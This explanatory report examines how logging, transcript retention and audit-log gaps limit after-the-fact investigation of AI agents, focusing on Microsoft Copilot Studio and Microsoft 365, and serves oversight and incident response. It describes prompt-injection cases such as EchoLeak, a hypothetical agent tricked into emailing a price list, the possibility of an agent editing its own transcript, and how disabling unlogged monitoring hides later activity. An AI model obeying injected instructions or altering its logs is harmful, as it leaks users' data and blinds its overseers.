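# Gaps in logging and retention that limit after-the-fact oversight of deployed AI agents

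## What records an AI agent leaves and who holds them

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as browsers, files, code and email to carry out tasks. It is built around a language model, which usually runs on the servers of the company that offers the model. Ordinary software passes the user's instruction to the model, carries out the actions the model requests and returns the results to it. This cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. An agent may go through many rounds with nobody watching, often with the user's own access to documents and accounts.

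When an agent causes harm, for example by sending a confidential file to a stranger, investigators need records to work out what happened. They may be the company's security staff, an outside auditor, a regulator or a court. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in guidance on agent risk from a scientific meeting in Singapore, say that agents must be auditable, meaning that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions during and after a run. In practice, the necessary records are scattered among several organisations with different logging and deletion practices.

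### One task from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, an employee of a wholesaler asks an agent to read a spreadsheet of supplier prices, search the web for competing offers and email a summary to the purchasing manager.

The agent software first assembles everything the model will see: the employee's instruction, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), descriptions of the available tools and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. It then sends it all to the model company. At this point, two records can already exist. The agent software can write the instruction into a transcript, which holds the session's prompts, responses, tool calls and, where kept, reasoning. The model company can keep its own copy of what its servers received and returned, along with usage and billing data.

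The model then returns a tool call, a request to use one tool with particular inputs, in this case to open the spreadsheet. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined what such a step leaves on disk. They installed OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine, took an image of the disk after each action and compared successive images. The transcript contained two entries for every tool call. One gave the tool's name, its inputs and a unique identifier; the other repeated the identifier and added the output, the time and an error flag. In the wholesaler's case, the output would be the text of the spreadsheet. The system that stores the spreadsheet can also add a line to its audit log, a list of events showing who did what and when, usually without the content. Because the model has to process the spreadsheet to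 summarise it, the text also goes to the model company.

When the agent searches the web, the search company receives the query, and each website the agent visits can log the time and network address of the visit, though the site's operator may not be able to tell an agent from a person. Bengio and colleagues describe one remedy, in which OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests cryptographically so that the site can verify that they came from the agent. A visitor log does not preserve the page itself, so if the page later changes, the transcript may hold the only copy of what the agent read.

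Finally, the agent sends the email. The mail server logs the sender, recipient and time, and the sent-mail folder and the manager's inbox hold the message. Throughout the task, the agent software may also have automatically sent records, called telemetry, to a monitoring system.

| Record | What it normally contains | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Prompts, responses, tool calls with their results, sometimes reasoning | The user, if the agent runs locally; the provider or the deployer, if it runs as an online service |
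| Audit log | Who did what and when | The deployer, often through the service provider's administration tools |
| Telemetry | Timings, model and tool names, errors; content only if someone switches it on | Whoever runs the collector, usually the deployer or a monitoring company it pays |
| Logs of the systems touched | File openings, web requests, mail deliveries | The owner of each system, including outsiders |
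| The model company's copy | Prompts (with any tool results inside them), outputs, usage and billing data | The model company, unless a zero data retention contract rules out storage of the content |

In this table, the provider is the company that develops the AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the wholesaler.

The location of a record determines which jurisdiction and legal process apply to it, according to *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of the traces that AI systems leave for investigators. Usage and billing logs may be the only evidence an investigator can obtain. When a company rents software as an online service, the supplier controls much of the logging from the start, so the company may know less about its own agent than a hobbyist running OpenClaw at home.

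### Why the inputs matter as much as the answers

Suppose the wholesaler's audit log shows that the employee's account opened the spreadsheet at 9:14. This entry is metadata, which describes an event but not what was said or read. The entry would be identical whether the employee asked for the file, the agent misread a vague request, or a scheduled job started the agent while the employee was away. It would also be identical if the agent had followed hidden instructions on a web page to fetch price lists, an attack known as prompt injection.

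EchoLeak shows why investigators need a record of what an agent read. It was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot's model disclose private data without any action by the user. An investigator who had only Copilot's output would see the leak but not its cause. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), which sets out a framework for tracing such failures, lists the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning traces as needed for a proper diagnosis. The public advisories left out the sensitive detail that would explain why the model complied.

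Investigators can often find out what conventional software did by running the task again. Gruber and Hilgert found that this does not work with OpenClaw, even when they fixed every condition under their control. Given the same request for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. Reruns can differ because the model's choices are partly random, its context changes as memory files change, and outside services return different answers on different days. Since a rerun shows only what the agent might have done, investigators have to rely on the original record to establish what it did.

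A model's chain of thought, the text it writes before it answers or acts, can help explain an agent's action by showing how the model interpreted a request and which alternatives it considered. However, an agent can store only what the model company returns, and Gruber and Hilgert note that the companies behind leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries and encrypted data instead of the full text. They found the summaries from one Gemini model informative. Even a full chain of thought is imperfect evidence, because models often omit the cues that shaped their answers.

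Researchers disagree somewhat about how well good records can establish what caused an agent's action. Gruber and Hilgert hold that an investigator can often follow the chain from a user's message through the agent's reasoning to the tool call. Staeves and colleagues are more cautious. They judge that established techniques are enough to find out which actions an AI system performed, but that linking those actions to a user's input requires techniques that do not yet exist. Their classification rests on judgement and a trial against one real investigation, so it is not conclusive, but their caution seems right for difficult cases. A transcript shows the order of events, which is good evidence of cause when the user asked for exactly what happened, but weaker evidence when the agent read many pages of other people's text between the request and the action.

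### Four questions for any incident

An investigator who arrives after the event can test each record with the same four questions.

Much of the content of an agent's actions goes unrecorded by default. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for sending telemetry to a collector that the customer chooses. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording the name of each tool an agent uses. As of April 2026, it made recording the tool's inputs and results opt-in, and advised software makers not to capture prompts and outputs unless the customer asks for them. A wholesaler with default settings would therefore learn that its agent used an email tool at 9:20, but nothing about the message. Other gaps are less deliberate. OpenClaw does not store the exact text that the model received at each step, so an investigator has to reconstruct it from files that may have changed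 since.

Two files on the same computer can be retained differently. OpenClaw's runtime logs record when each run and tool call began and ended. The software sets a fixed limit of 24 hours on these log files and deletes older ones at the next start-up. When a user deletes a session, however, the software only renames the transcript and removes it from the index, so the content stays on disk.

An investigator may be unable to read a record even when it exists in full. The company whose servers hold it may have no duty to hand it over, or may do so only under a court order from its own country. Encryption can also block access to records stored locally. Some model companies return encrypted reasoning, which is saved on the user's own disk but which neither the user nor the police can read.

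Investigators may not be able to trust these records, because intruders are known to alter or delete logs on the machines they enter. If an agent's transcript is stored in an ordinary file, any program with write permission can also change it, and that may include the agent itself. Comparing independent records helps. Gruber and Hilgert suggest looking for tool calls that appear in OpenClaw's runtime logs but not in the transcript, since this can point to tampering. But OpenClaw deletes its runtime logs after a day, so this check soon becomes impossible unless a copy is kept elsewhere.

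### The retention rule

Of the four questions, the one about keeping records has a simple arithmetic. Let R be the retention window, meaning how long a record exists before its holder deletes it. Let D be the discovery delay, the time between the event and the moment someone realises that it needs investigating. Let H be the time it then takes to put a legal hold in place, an instruction to stop deleting records that an investigation or lawsuit may need. The record survives only if

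D + H < R.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent ran on 2 March, and hidden text on a web page caused it to send the whole spreadsheet to an outside address. A supplier complains 43 days later, on 14 April, and the company's lawyers need another nine days to find the right systems and stop the deletion, for a total of 52 days. The mail server keeps its logs for 90 days, so the company can prove that a message left and where it went. But the agent's transcript, which contained the text of the web page, was kept for only 30 days. It was deleted on 1 April, 13 days before the complaint, so a faster legal team could not have saved it. The model company may still have a copy, but that copy has its own retention window and needs a separate request, which makes H longer.

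The best-known figures for D come from general computer security. *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, published in 2024 by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with agencies from eight other countries, warns that default log retention periods are often too short. It says that discovering an incident can take up to 18 months, and that some malware sits in a network for 70 to 200 days before it does visible damage. These figures describe intrusions, not agents, and 18 months is the far end of the range. They fit an agent that quietly leaks data, which is much like an intrusion, better than one that deletes the wrong folder, which someone will probably notice within hours.

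Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, guidance for customers who build agents, proposes keeping debugging logs for 7 to 14 days, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. It assigns incident investigation to the operational logs. If those are kept for 90 days and the hold takes nine days to place, someone has to notice the problem within about 80 days. A leak that stays hidden for 200 days could not be investigated from these logs, and after 18 months even a compliance log kept for one year would have been deleted.

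Meeting the rule is necessary but not sufficient. Many systems overwrite their oldest logs when storage fills up, whatever the written policy, so the actual retention window can be shorter than the official one. A long window also doesn't help with content that nobody recorded.

### Why organisations limit their logs

Carelessness explains only some of these gaps. Companies also have reason to avoid keeping a full record of an agent's work, because it can contain sensitive information. The wholesaler's transcript includes its price list. A transcript from an agent in the personnel department would include salaries, sick notes and letters from people who never agreed to have them recorded. Privacy law may require a company to collect less of this personal data and to delete it sooner.

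Logs can also expose confidential material that contains no personal data. If an agent retrieves board papers, a log with complete tool results would show them to the engineers who run the monitoring system, who usually should not see them. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing regulation, storage costs and the need for different access rules. Prompts and outputs are often large, and AWS describes debugging logs as expensive to keep for longer than two weeks.

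A log that gathers passwords, customer data and internal documents in one place is also worth stealing. ASD's ACSC gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that has targeted critical infrastructure since 2021 and that searched its victims' security logs for successful logins. Bengio and colleagues cite a similar warning from Google that agents' logs become a target and need their own protection.

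Organisations have options between recording everything and recording nothing. For systems in live use, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping sensitive content in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the telemetry. Ezell and colleagues would keep records longer where an agent can spend money or enter a user's accounts, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. AWS advises removing personal data before the log reaches storage, because every later reading of the log would otherwise be a data protection problem. That protects people, but it can remove evidence. In the wholesaler's case, the outside email address is personal data, and it is the first thing an investigator would want to know.

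## Microsoft Copilot Studio: transcripts deleted after 30 days, with sources left out

Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents with little or no programming. An employee, whom Microsoft calls a maker, writes the agent's instructions, connects it to documents and tools, and publishes it to a website, the workplace chat program Teams or another channel. The product began as a chatbot builder named Power Virtual Agents, but its agents now do more than answer questions. Computer use, which lets an agent operate browsers and desktop programs for a user, became generally available in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio*. Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, from November 2026, describes agents that work in Teams and Outlook and have their own Microsoft 365 account and a place in the organisation chart.

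A Copilot Studio agent's transcript is the fullest record of what it did. Copilot Studio saves the transcript in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database, which companies divide into separate environments. Each environment has its own data, settings and administrators, so two agents in the same company can leave very different records.

### What a transcript contains

Dataverse stores the transcripts in a table with one or more rows per conversation. Microsoft's *Download conversation transcripts in Power Apps* lists the fields in each row, which include the start time, the agent's name and ID, the company's ID and the conversation, stored as a log of timestamped activities. These activities include messages, which contain the text and attachments that the user and the agent exchanged, and events, which carry information between programs.

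The events in a transcript make it useful to an investigator. Microsoft's *Open the Hood*, a guide for people who build and support these agents, describes a customer's agent that sometimes gave no reply and no error message. In one test, a user asked how to submit an expense report. The record showed that a lookup took 34 seconds and that three document sources returned nothing, because the company had moved its documents months earlier. The agent then fell back on searching the entire document index, which took another 62 seconds. Its answer was ready after about 130 seconds in total, but Copilot Studio had cut it off at about 120, so the visible conversation contained only the user's question.

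A live transcript includes details of each step, such as its type and its start and end times, only if someone has switched on "enhanced transcripts" for the agent. These step records also show which document sources the agent searched and what they returned. With the setting off, an investigator may have the question and the answer but not the text the agent read in between, which is the most important evidence in a case like EchoLeak.

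The transcript also does not name the user. Copilot Studio hashes the user's ID before writing it, converting it into a string that nobody can simply read back. An investigator can tell that two conversations came from the same user only if the website or app running the agent supplies a stable ID for each person. Otherwise, every conversation gets a new ID. To identify the user, the investigator needs another record, usually the audit log.

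Microsoft withholds the full prompt that Copilot Studio assembles for the model because it contains safety rules and internal logic, which Microsoft considers a security risk to expose. The transcript includes the agent's chain of thought only when the maker has chosen a deep reasoning model. With other models, it contains the agent's plan but not the reasoning behind it.

### The 30-day deletion job

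A scheduled job in Dataverse deletes transcripts older than 30 days. Microsoft described a similar default job when the product was still called Power Virtual Agents, so automatic deletion predates agents that send email and operate other software.

An administrator who wants to keep transcripts longer has to replace the deletion job. Following Microsoft's instructions, the administrator opens the advanced settings, finds the list of recurring bulk deletion jobs, and cancels the one for transcripts older than a month. The administrator then creates a new job that selects the transcript table, sets an age limit (Microsoft's example is 12 months) and runs every day. The old job has to be canceled first because it would otherwise keep deleting transcripts after a month, even with a longer limit in the new job.

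This takes a few minutes and requires no special licence, but somebody has to know that the job exists. Deleting the transcripts affects no other data in the environment, according to a Microsoft support article, so no program fails as a result and little else draws attention to the job. A company can also copy the table continuously to Microsoft Fabric, a data analysis service, which keeps whatever it has received. *Open the Hood* recommends this for analysts who study trends over months. It would be equally useful to investigators if the copying began before the incident.

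R in the retention rule is 30 days unless someone has changed it. To place a hold on the transcripts, a company has to cancel the deletion job. Each environment has its own database, so a company that doesn't know which agent caused the harm may have to cancel the job in many environments.

### What never reaches the transcript

Copilot Studio leaves some material out of transcripts from the start. As of May 2026, Microsoft listed four exclusions: answers that use SharePoint as a knowledge source, agents in developer environments, agents in Dataverse for Teams environments, and Microsoft 365 Copilot agents.

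Many workplace agents exist mainly to answer questions from SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and sharing company documents. If one of these answers discloses a confidential document, the transcript does not include that answer. An investigator can see that someone asked about redundancy plans, for example, but not how the agent replied.

Microsoft's accounts differ on which answers are missing from the transcripts. According to three pages of its product documentation, transcripts leave out every answer that uses SharePoint as a knowledge source. *Open the Hood* limits the exclusion to answers that refer to documents containing sensitive data, and calls it a privacy safeguard. Even then, the missing answers are those most likely to matter after a leak. It is safer to rely on the documentation when planning an investigation. A company can check its own agents by asking one question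 about an ordinary document and another about a sensitive one, then seeing which answers appear in the transcripts.

Copilot Studio writes no transcripts for agents in developer environments. This omission once had a limited effect because these environments are meant for building and testing. But the November 2026 guidance on governing agents describes a setting that gives each maker a personal developer environment instead of placing everyone in a shared one. The setting has safety benefits, since it lets administrators restrict which tools experimental agents may use. It also means that an agent can be connected to real company data while its maker is still finding its faults, and leave no transcript of what it did.

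Dataverse for Teams is a smaller version of the Dataverse database, for apps and agents that people build inside Teams. An agent there may serve a whole department, but an investigator will again find no transcript.

Investigators lose less from the exclusion of Microsoft 365 Copilot agents, which run inside Microsoft's office assistant. Microsoft says its Purview tools for security, legal and compliance staff cover these agents, and Purview can retain the users' prompts and the agents' responses. Investigators still lack the Dataverse record of the steps between prompt and response.

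### Who can read transcripts and who can switch them off

Anyone who wants to read an agent's transcripts in Dataverse, including the agent's maker, needs a security role named Bot Transcript Viewer. Only an administrator can grant this role, and does so when sharing the agent. This protects users from curious colleagues, but the person who best understands a faulty agent may have to wait for permission to see what it did, while the transcripts get closer to their 30-day deletion date.

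Downloading transcripts from Copilot Studio itself is easier than getting them from Dataverse, but they contain less information. Authorised users can download up to seven days of sessions at a time from the past 29 days. Each file contains the user's first message, the exchange of messages and the outcome of the session. The format has no field for tool calls, so someone who wants to know what the agent sent to an email tool has to use the Dataverse version.

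Administrators control two further settings for each environment. One removes the option to view and download transcripts in Copilot Studio, without affecting whether Dataverse stores them. The other stops Dataverse from storing them. An administrator of the whole organisation can apply either setting to a group of environments, and administrators of the individual environments can't then reverse it.

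If someone has only blocked viewing, an administrator can lift the block and read the transcripts. But if someone has turned off saving, Microsoft states that conversations held during that time remain unavailable even after saving is turned back on. Transcripts from before the change remain until the deletion job removes them. Saving can also continue for up to 24 hours after it is turned off, so an investigator may still find a few conversations from the first day.

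### Microsoft's reasons

Microsoft says a company might restrict or stop transcripts because agents may handle sensitive data that the company does not want people to download, or because the transcript table can grow quickly as people use the agents.

Transcripts include what users typed and what the agent's tools returned, so a reader might see sensitive data, such as customer records from a database they have no right to open. This is a good reason to restrict who can read transcripts but a weaker reason not to save them, because the viewer role and the download block already address the risk. Turning off transcripts also does not remove the conversation from Microsoft's systems. Purview normally keeps a second copy of prompts and responses in a hidden folder of the user's mailbox, and a company that wants no text kept has to set a separate policy for that copy. Storing sensitive content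 separately, as OpenTelemetry advises, would protect the same data and preserve the evidence.

Storage is the better explanation for why the deletion job exists. But Microsoft gives no figures to justify 30 days, and its instructions use 12 months as the example of a longer window. A company with a busy customer service agent might reasonably decide that storing a year of transcripts costs too much, but a company with a small agent that can send email and open contracts would save little by deleting them after a month.

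### How long the audit log lasts

Once the transcript is deleted, the organisation's audit log becomes the main record of the agent's use. Purview adds an entry to this log when a signed-in user interacts with an agent. According to Microsoft, the entry records the user, the time, the agent's name and version, the app where the conversation took place, and references to the files, emails or other items that the agent accessed. It contains an ID for each message but not its text.

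How long Microsoft keeps an entry depends on the kind of activity and the licence of the person who performed it. E5 is one of Microsoft's more expensive licences for large organisations, and companies can buy add-ons that give the same audit rights. The table combines Microsoft's published default retention periods and options.

| User's licence | Email, SharePoint, OneDrive and sign-in entries | Copilot Studio entries |
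|---|---|---|
| Without E5 or an equivalent add-on, including guests | 180 days | 180 days |
| E5 or an equivalent add-on | One year | 180 days; up to one year if the company sets its own policy |
| E5 with the 10-year add-on | One year; up to ten years with a policy | 180 days; up to ten years with a policy |

Audit entries for agent conversations expire after 180 days, even for a company that pays for E5, unless an administrator has created a retention policy for them. Such a policy can also shorten the period to as little as seven days. A company with E5 may wrongly believe that it has a year of audit history for its agents, because E5 automatically keeps some entries for a year. That one-year period covers only Exchange (Microsoft's email system), SharePoint, OneDrive and the sign-in service Entra, and Microsoft categorizes agent conversations separately.

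Purview sets an entry's expiry date when it writes the entry. If a company discovers a leak and then buys a licence with longer retention, the longer period applies only to new entries, so the company has to export the old ones before they expire. Smaller firms may have no entries to export, because auditing is not on by default for Microsoft's small and medium business licences, according to a Microsoft warning quoted in *Troubleshoot Missing AI Prompts in Purview Activity Explorer* (Bertram, 2026).

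ASD, the Australian agency behind the logging guidance discussed earlier, recommends keeping certain types of log for at least seven years, which is longer than either default period. In Microsoft's system, keeping logs that long requires the 10-year add-on.

### A leak noticed on day 45

Suppose the wholesaler uses a Copilot Studio agent for supplier correspondence, with default settings and no E5 licences. On day 0, an employee asks it to handle a supplier's email. The email contains hidden instructions, and the agent sends the internal price list to an outside address. On day 45, a customer mentions having seen the prices.

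| Record | Retention window | Position on day 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript in Dataverse | 30 days | Deleted about 15 days earlier |
| Audit entry for the conversation | 180 days | 135 days left |
| Audit entries for email and files | 180 days (one year with E5) | 135 days left (320 with E5) |
| Prompts and responses in the employee's mailbox | Set by the company's retention policy | Present, deleted or about to be deleted |

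The leak was discovered 15 days after the transcript was deleted, so even an immediate hold would have been too late. The company can still use the audit log to identify the employee, the agent and the time, and to see that the agent accessed the supplier's email and the price list. If the sent message is still in the mailbox, it shows the recipient's address. This is enough to confirm the leak and warn the people affected.

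The audit entry also records whether Microsoft's software detected a prompt injection in an item the agent accessed. A detection would be strong evidence of an attack, but a negative result would mean little, since a successful attack may well have succeeded because the software missed it.

The cause is much harder to establish. The audit log does not contain the employee's request, the agent's plan or the inputs to the tool call that sent the price list. If the supplier's email still exists, investigators can find the hidden text in it. If that text contains an instruction to send the price list, prompt injection would be by far the most likely explanation, but investigators would still be inferring the connection from two separate items.

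The company in the example would have even less to review if its agent served visitors to a public website who never sign in. Their conversations produce no audit entry, according to Datadog's *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026). Application Insights, a Microsoft monitoring service, can capture message text and, with tracing enabled, the inputs and results of tool calls. According to Microsoft's *Capture telemetry with Application Insights*, the company has to connect the agent to the service and choose to log those details, so it helps only if the company did so before day 0.

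The remaining copy is in the employee's mailbox. If that mailbox is in Microsoft's cloud, legal and compliance staff can search it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence. Without a deletion policy, the messages normally stay there unless someone removes them, but some organisations delete them on much the same schedule as the transcripts. The University of Manchester announced in *Copilot chats and Teams meeting recaps to expire after 30 days* that it would delete every Copilot prompt and response after 30 days to avoid holding unnecessary information.

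Under such a policy, Microsoft typically takes one to seven days to move an expired message to a second hidden folder, keeps it there for at least a day, and then takes another one to seven days to delete it permanently. With a 30-day policy, the wholesaler's messages would therefore disappear between about day 33 and day 45. A legal hold on the mailbox suspends the final deletion, so a company that places one on the day of the complaint might still save them.

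Companies should also check that the retention policy they rely on still applies. Redmond (2026) reports in *Copilot Retention Policies Cover for Interactions and Memory* that in late October 2026 Microsoft began removing Copilot conversations from older policies that covered them together with Teams chats. A company with one of these policies has to create a new one for Copilot. Microsoft also warns in *Configure and verify compliance governance* that when an agent has its own account, investigators have to name it as a source, or its conversations will be missing from the search and the legal hold.

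If the mailbox copy survives, it contains what the employee typed and what the agent replied, so the company can tell whether the employee asked the agent to send the price list. However, it does not record each tool call and its result. If the employee asked only for a polite reply to the supplier, investigators would still have to decide, without the transcript, whether the agent misunderstood the request or obeyed the hidden text.

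## Microsoft 365: audit entries that were never written

Once its transcript was gone, the wholesaler had to rely on the audit log, which can help only if Microsoft's software wrote the entries. In 2023, many victims of a major intrusion lacked a log that Microsoft wrote only for customers who paid extra. In 2025, two security companies found that Microsoft's software was failing to write entries that every customer had reason to expect.

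### The 2023 theft of government email

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into mailboxes at 22 organisations using Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private experts. The intruders had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that show a user has logged in, so the email system accepted them as legitimate users. The victims depended on a supplier's logs in the same way that a company using Copilot does, although the intruders didn't use an AI agent.

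The State Department was the first victim to notice. Its security staff had written an alarm, nicknamed Big Yellow Taxi, that compared the programs opening each mailbox with the usual pattern. The alarm relied on MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied at the time only with its premium audit product. State had that product through its G5 licence, the government counterpart of E5, but few if any of the other victims did.

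The licence alone would not have been enough. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations examined this log in detail because it is so large. State's staff had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access and investigated these alerts even though the same rule had produced false alarms before. They contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

Other victims had much less log data. Microsoft switched on the detailed logging for them after the discovery, but it had no entries for the weeks before because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the intruders had taken its data on 21 June. Audit logs that Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June, 15 days earlier. Commerce asked for Microsoft's internal logs to make its own assessment, but received only part of what it needed. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble checking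 Microsoft's account of earlier activity for the same reason.

The missing log, MailItemsAccessed, would probably have recorded the intrusion. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran a test imitating the intruders' method of extracting email and concluded that they could not have avoided leaving entries in the log.

### The unexplained theft of the signing key

Microsoft also lacked logs of its own that would show how Storm-0558 had obtained the key. It drew up 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) presented one as the most probable. In this hypothesis, a signing system crashed in April 2021 and left a snapshot of its memory that wrongly included the key. Staff then moved the snapshot to a less protected network, where the intruders reached it through an engineer's account. Microsoft said it had no log of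 the intruders taking the snapshot because of its log retention policies.

In March 2024, Microsoft corrected its public account to say that it had not found any snapshot containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that Microsoft realised this soon after publishing the original and told the Board in November, but did not correct the public version for months. Customers who relied on that version had no way of knowing whether the intruders' route to the key was still open, but believed that Microsoft had found the cause and fixed it.

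The retention rule helps explain the loss. Storm-0558 was in Microsoft's corporate network between April and August 2021, and Microsoft discovered the misuse of the key on 26 June 2023. If the group took the key during that earlier intrusion, which Microsoft believes but has not shown, the discovery delay D was 22 to 26 months, longer than the 18 months in the Australian logging guidance. The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to such keys and keep the logs for as long as a key is in use, plus at least two years. Microsoft revoked the 2016 key in June 2023, so it would have had to keep that key's logs until at least 2025.

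### What Microsoft changed

In July 2023, while the intrusion was still in the news, Microsoft promised standard customers detailed logs of email access and more than 30 other types of log data at no extra cost (*Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility*). It also doubled their default retention period from 90 days to 180.

The longer retention arrived before the email logs. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Purview Audit Standard Perks May Not Arrive Until 2024* (2023) reports that in October 2023 the security architect Nathan McNulty pointed out that standard customers would not get MailItemsAccessed until September 2024. US federal agencies had priority. Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities* reports that some of them tested the wider logs for six months, and that Microsoft then opened the logs to every agency, whatever its licence.

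Administrators of mailboxes with customised audit settings also had to act before the new entries would appear. Microsoft's *MC711333* (2024), a notice to administrators, explains that they could reset such a mailbox to the defaults or add the new events by hand. If they added the events by hand, they would have to do so again whenever Microsoft extended the defaults.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that every access to a customer's business data, including access by the cloud company itself, should produce a log entry that the customer can read without paying extra, and that cloud companies should keep these entries for at least six months by default. The recommendation would cover an AI assistant that opens a company's files. Microsoft responded to the review by promising "even more robust sensors and logs" (Fortune, 2024).

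### Copilot summaries with no record of the file

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without any record in the audit log that it had accessed the file. Korman is chief technology officer of Pistachio, a company that sells security training and monitoring, and he was trying to produce Copilot audit entries to test a product that Pistachio was developing.

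Normally, the audit log records this kind of access as a Copilot interaction, with a reference to the file. It does not record the user as having opened the file directly, and Korman considers this correct. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he describes the log in the faulty cases as empty. *AI assistant*, a report by the German technology site heise online, instead describes an empty log entry. If heise online is right, an investigator might still have seen that someone used Copilot, but not which document Copilot read.

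The fault depended on how the user asked for the summary. Someone who knew this could deliberately keep a file out of the log, even one they had never opened through Copilot before. The omission could also happen by accident. Korman gives the example of an employee who collects documents before leaving to start a competing business. The company might later search the audit log for those documents and find no sign that the employee had read them.

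Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, had already described the fault in a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. The fault therefore lasted at least a year, during which anyone who had watched the talk could have used it.

It is less clear how often entries went missing, since neither Korman nor Microsoft has published a rate. Pistachio tells companies that used Copilot before the fix that their audit logs are probably wrong. The evidence is that Korman came across the fault by accident, which suggests that it was not rare, but he could not retrieve the conversation in which it first happened.

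### Microsoft's decision not to tell customers

On 7 July, Microsoft's security response centre marked the case as one it was trying to reproduce. By 10 July, Copilot's behaviour had changed. When Korman asked why, the centre moved the case to the next stage without explaining. On 2 August, it told him that it would release the full fix on 17 August and that he could publish on 18 August.

Korman then asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. CVE is a public catalogue that numbers known security flaws so that customers and researchers can look them up. Microsoft refused to issue a number, on the grounds that it would install the fix in Copilot automatically and customers would not need to do anything.

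This did not seem to fit Microsoft's own policy. The Cyber Safety Review Board had urged cloud companies to publish all their vulnerabilities through the CVE system, even when customers have nothing to install. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) introduced CVE numbers for its cloud services in June 2024. According to heise online, Microsoft promised them for critical flaws even where customers did not have to act. When Korman pointed to the policy, Microsoft replied that it had rated this flaw "important", one level too low to qualify. On 14 August, it told him it did not plan to inform customers.

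Korman accepts that the rating put the flaw outside Microsoft's rule, but he objects to the rule. He argues that Microsoft should base its decision on whether customers need to assess their own risk, and that here they clearly did. Some customers rely on the log to meet legal duties, such as those in HIPAA, the US health privacy law, and others may use it as evidence in court.

He has the better argument. Microsoft's reason holds for the software, which customers did not have to update. But the update did not restore the missing entries, and customers who knew about the defect could have looked for signs of them elsewhere. If a user's mailbox held a copy of a prompt asking for a summary of a particular file, and the audit log had no matching reference, an entry was probably missing.

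This check works only while the mailbox copies exist. A company with a 30-day deletion policy that placed a hold on 18 August, the day Korman's account appeared, would have recovered nothing from before early July, and so would have lost most of the year in which the defect was publicly known. An announcement in July would have saved copies from some of those weeks. It would also have told more people about the fault before the fix was complete, but that reason for silence no longer applied once the fix was out.

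Microsoft could also have told customers about the defect without issuing a CVE number, since it already sends administrators notices such as the one about mailbox settings. Instead, most customers could learn of it only from Korman, the press or a public database entry such as the AI Incident Database's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Allegedly Allowed File Access Without Audit Log Entry*.

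### Datadog's tests of Copilot Studio

A few weeks later, researchers at the monitoring company Datadog found a similar problem in Copilot Studio, where audit entries were missing for changes that people make to an agent, such as deciding who can use it. Microsoft's documentation lists these administrative events as included in every customer's audit log by default.

Datadog noticed that some of these events were missing while studying how attackers might misuse Copilot Studio for phishing, and then tested them one by one. The researchers created an agent, changed its authentication and monitoring settings, shared it and published it. After 30 minutes, the audit log contained only two kinds of Copilot Studio entry, for the agent's creation and for calls to the service. Because entries can arrive late, the researchers waited 24 hours and searched again in Purview. Four kinds of event on Microsoft's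 list were missing from the results.

| Change to the agent | What an attacker could do without a record | Later results |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication settings | Open the agent to anonymous visitors | Recorded in October 2025; unreliable from November |
| Application Insights settings | Turn off the monitoring of conversations | Recorded in October 2025; unreliable from November |
| Sharing | Give other people in the company access | Recorded since October 2025 |
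| Publishing | Put the altered agent into use | Recorded since October 2025 |

Datadog found the gaps on 29 August 2025 and reported them on 2 September. Microsoft reproduced the problem within two weeks and rated it "important", the same rating it had given the Copilot defect. Microsoft had repaired the logging by 5 October, and Datadog confirmed in mid-October that all four kinds of event now appeared. The date the problem began is unknown.

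On 13 November, Datadog told Microsoft that changes to authentication and to Application Insights were again missing from the log. In December, Microsoft said that another fix would be ready by 15 January 2026. On 16 January, one of the two events appeared in the log only some of the time, and the other was still missing. Datadog sent more test data, and on 2 March Microsoft replied that its engineers could not reproduce the fault. Datadog was still seeing the problem when it published its findings on 10 March.

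Both companies may have reported their results accurately. One set of tests can easily miss an intermittent fault, and a cloud service may behave differently for different customers. Datadog does not say how many trials it ran or how many customer accounts it used, so its results do not show how widespread the later fault was. It also sells products that monitor these events. But Microsoft had reproduced the original problem and announced a second fix, so there is little reason to doubt that the events were unreliable.

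### Why an unrecorded change to logging matters most

Most missing entries hide a single action, but a missing entry for turning off a log can hide everything the log would have recorded afterwards.

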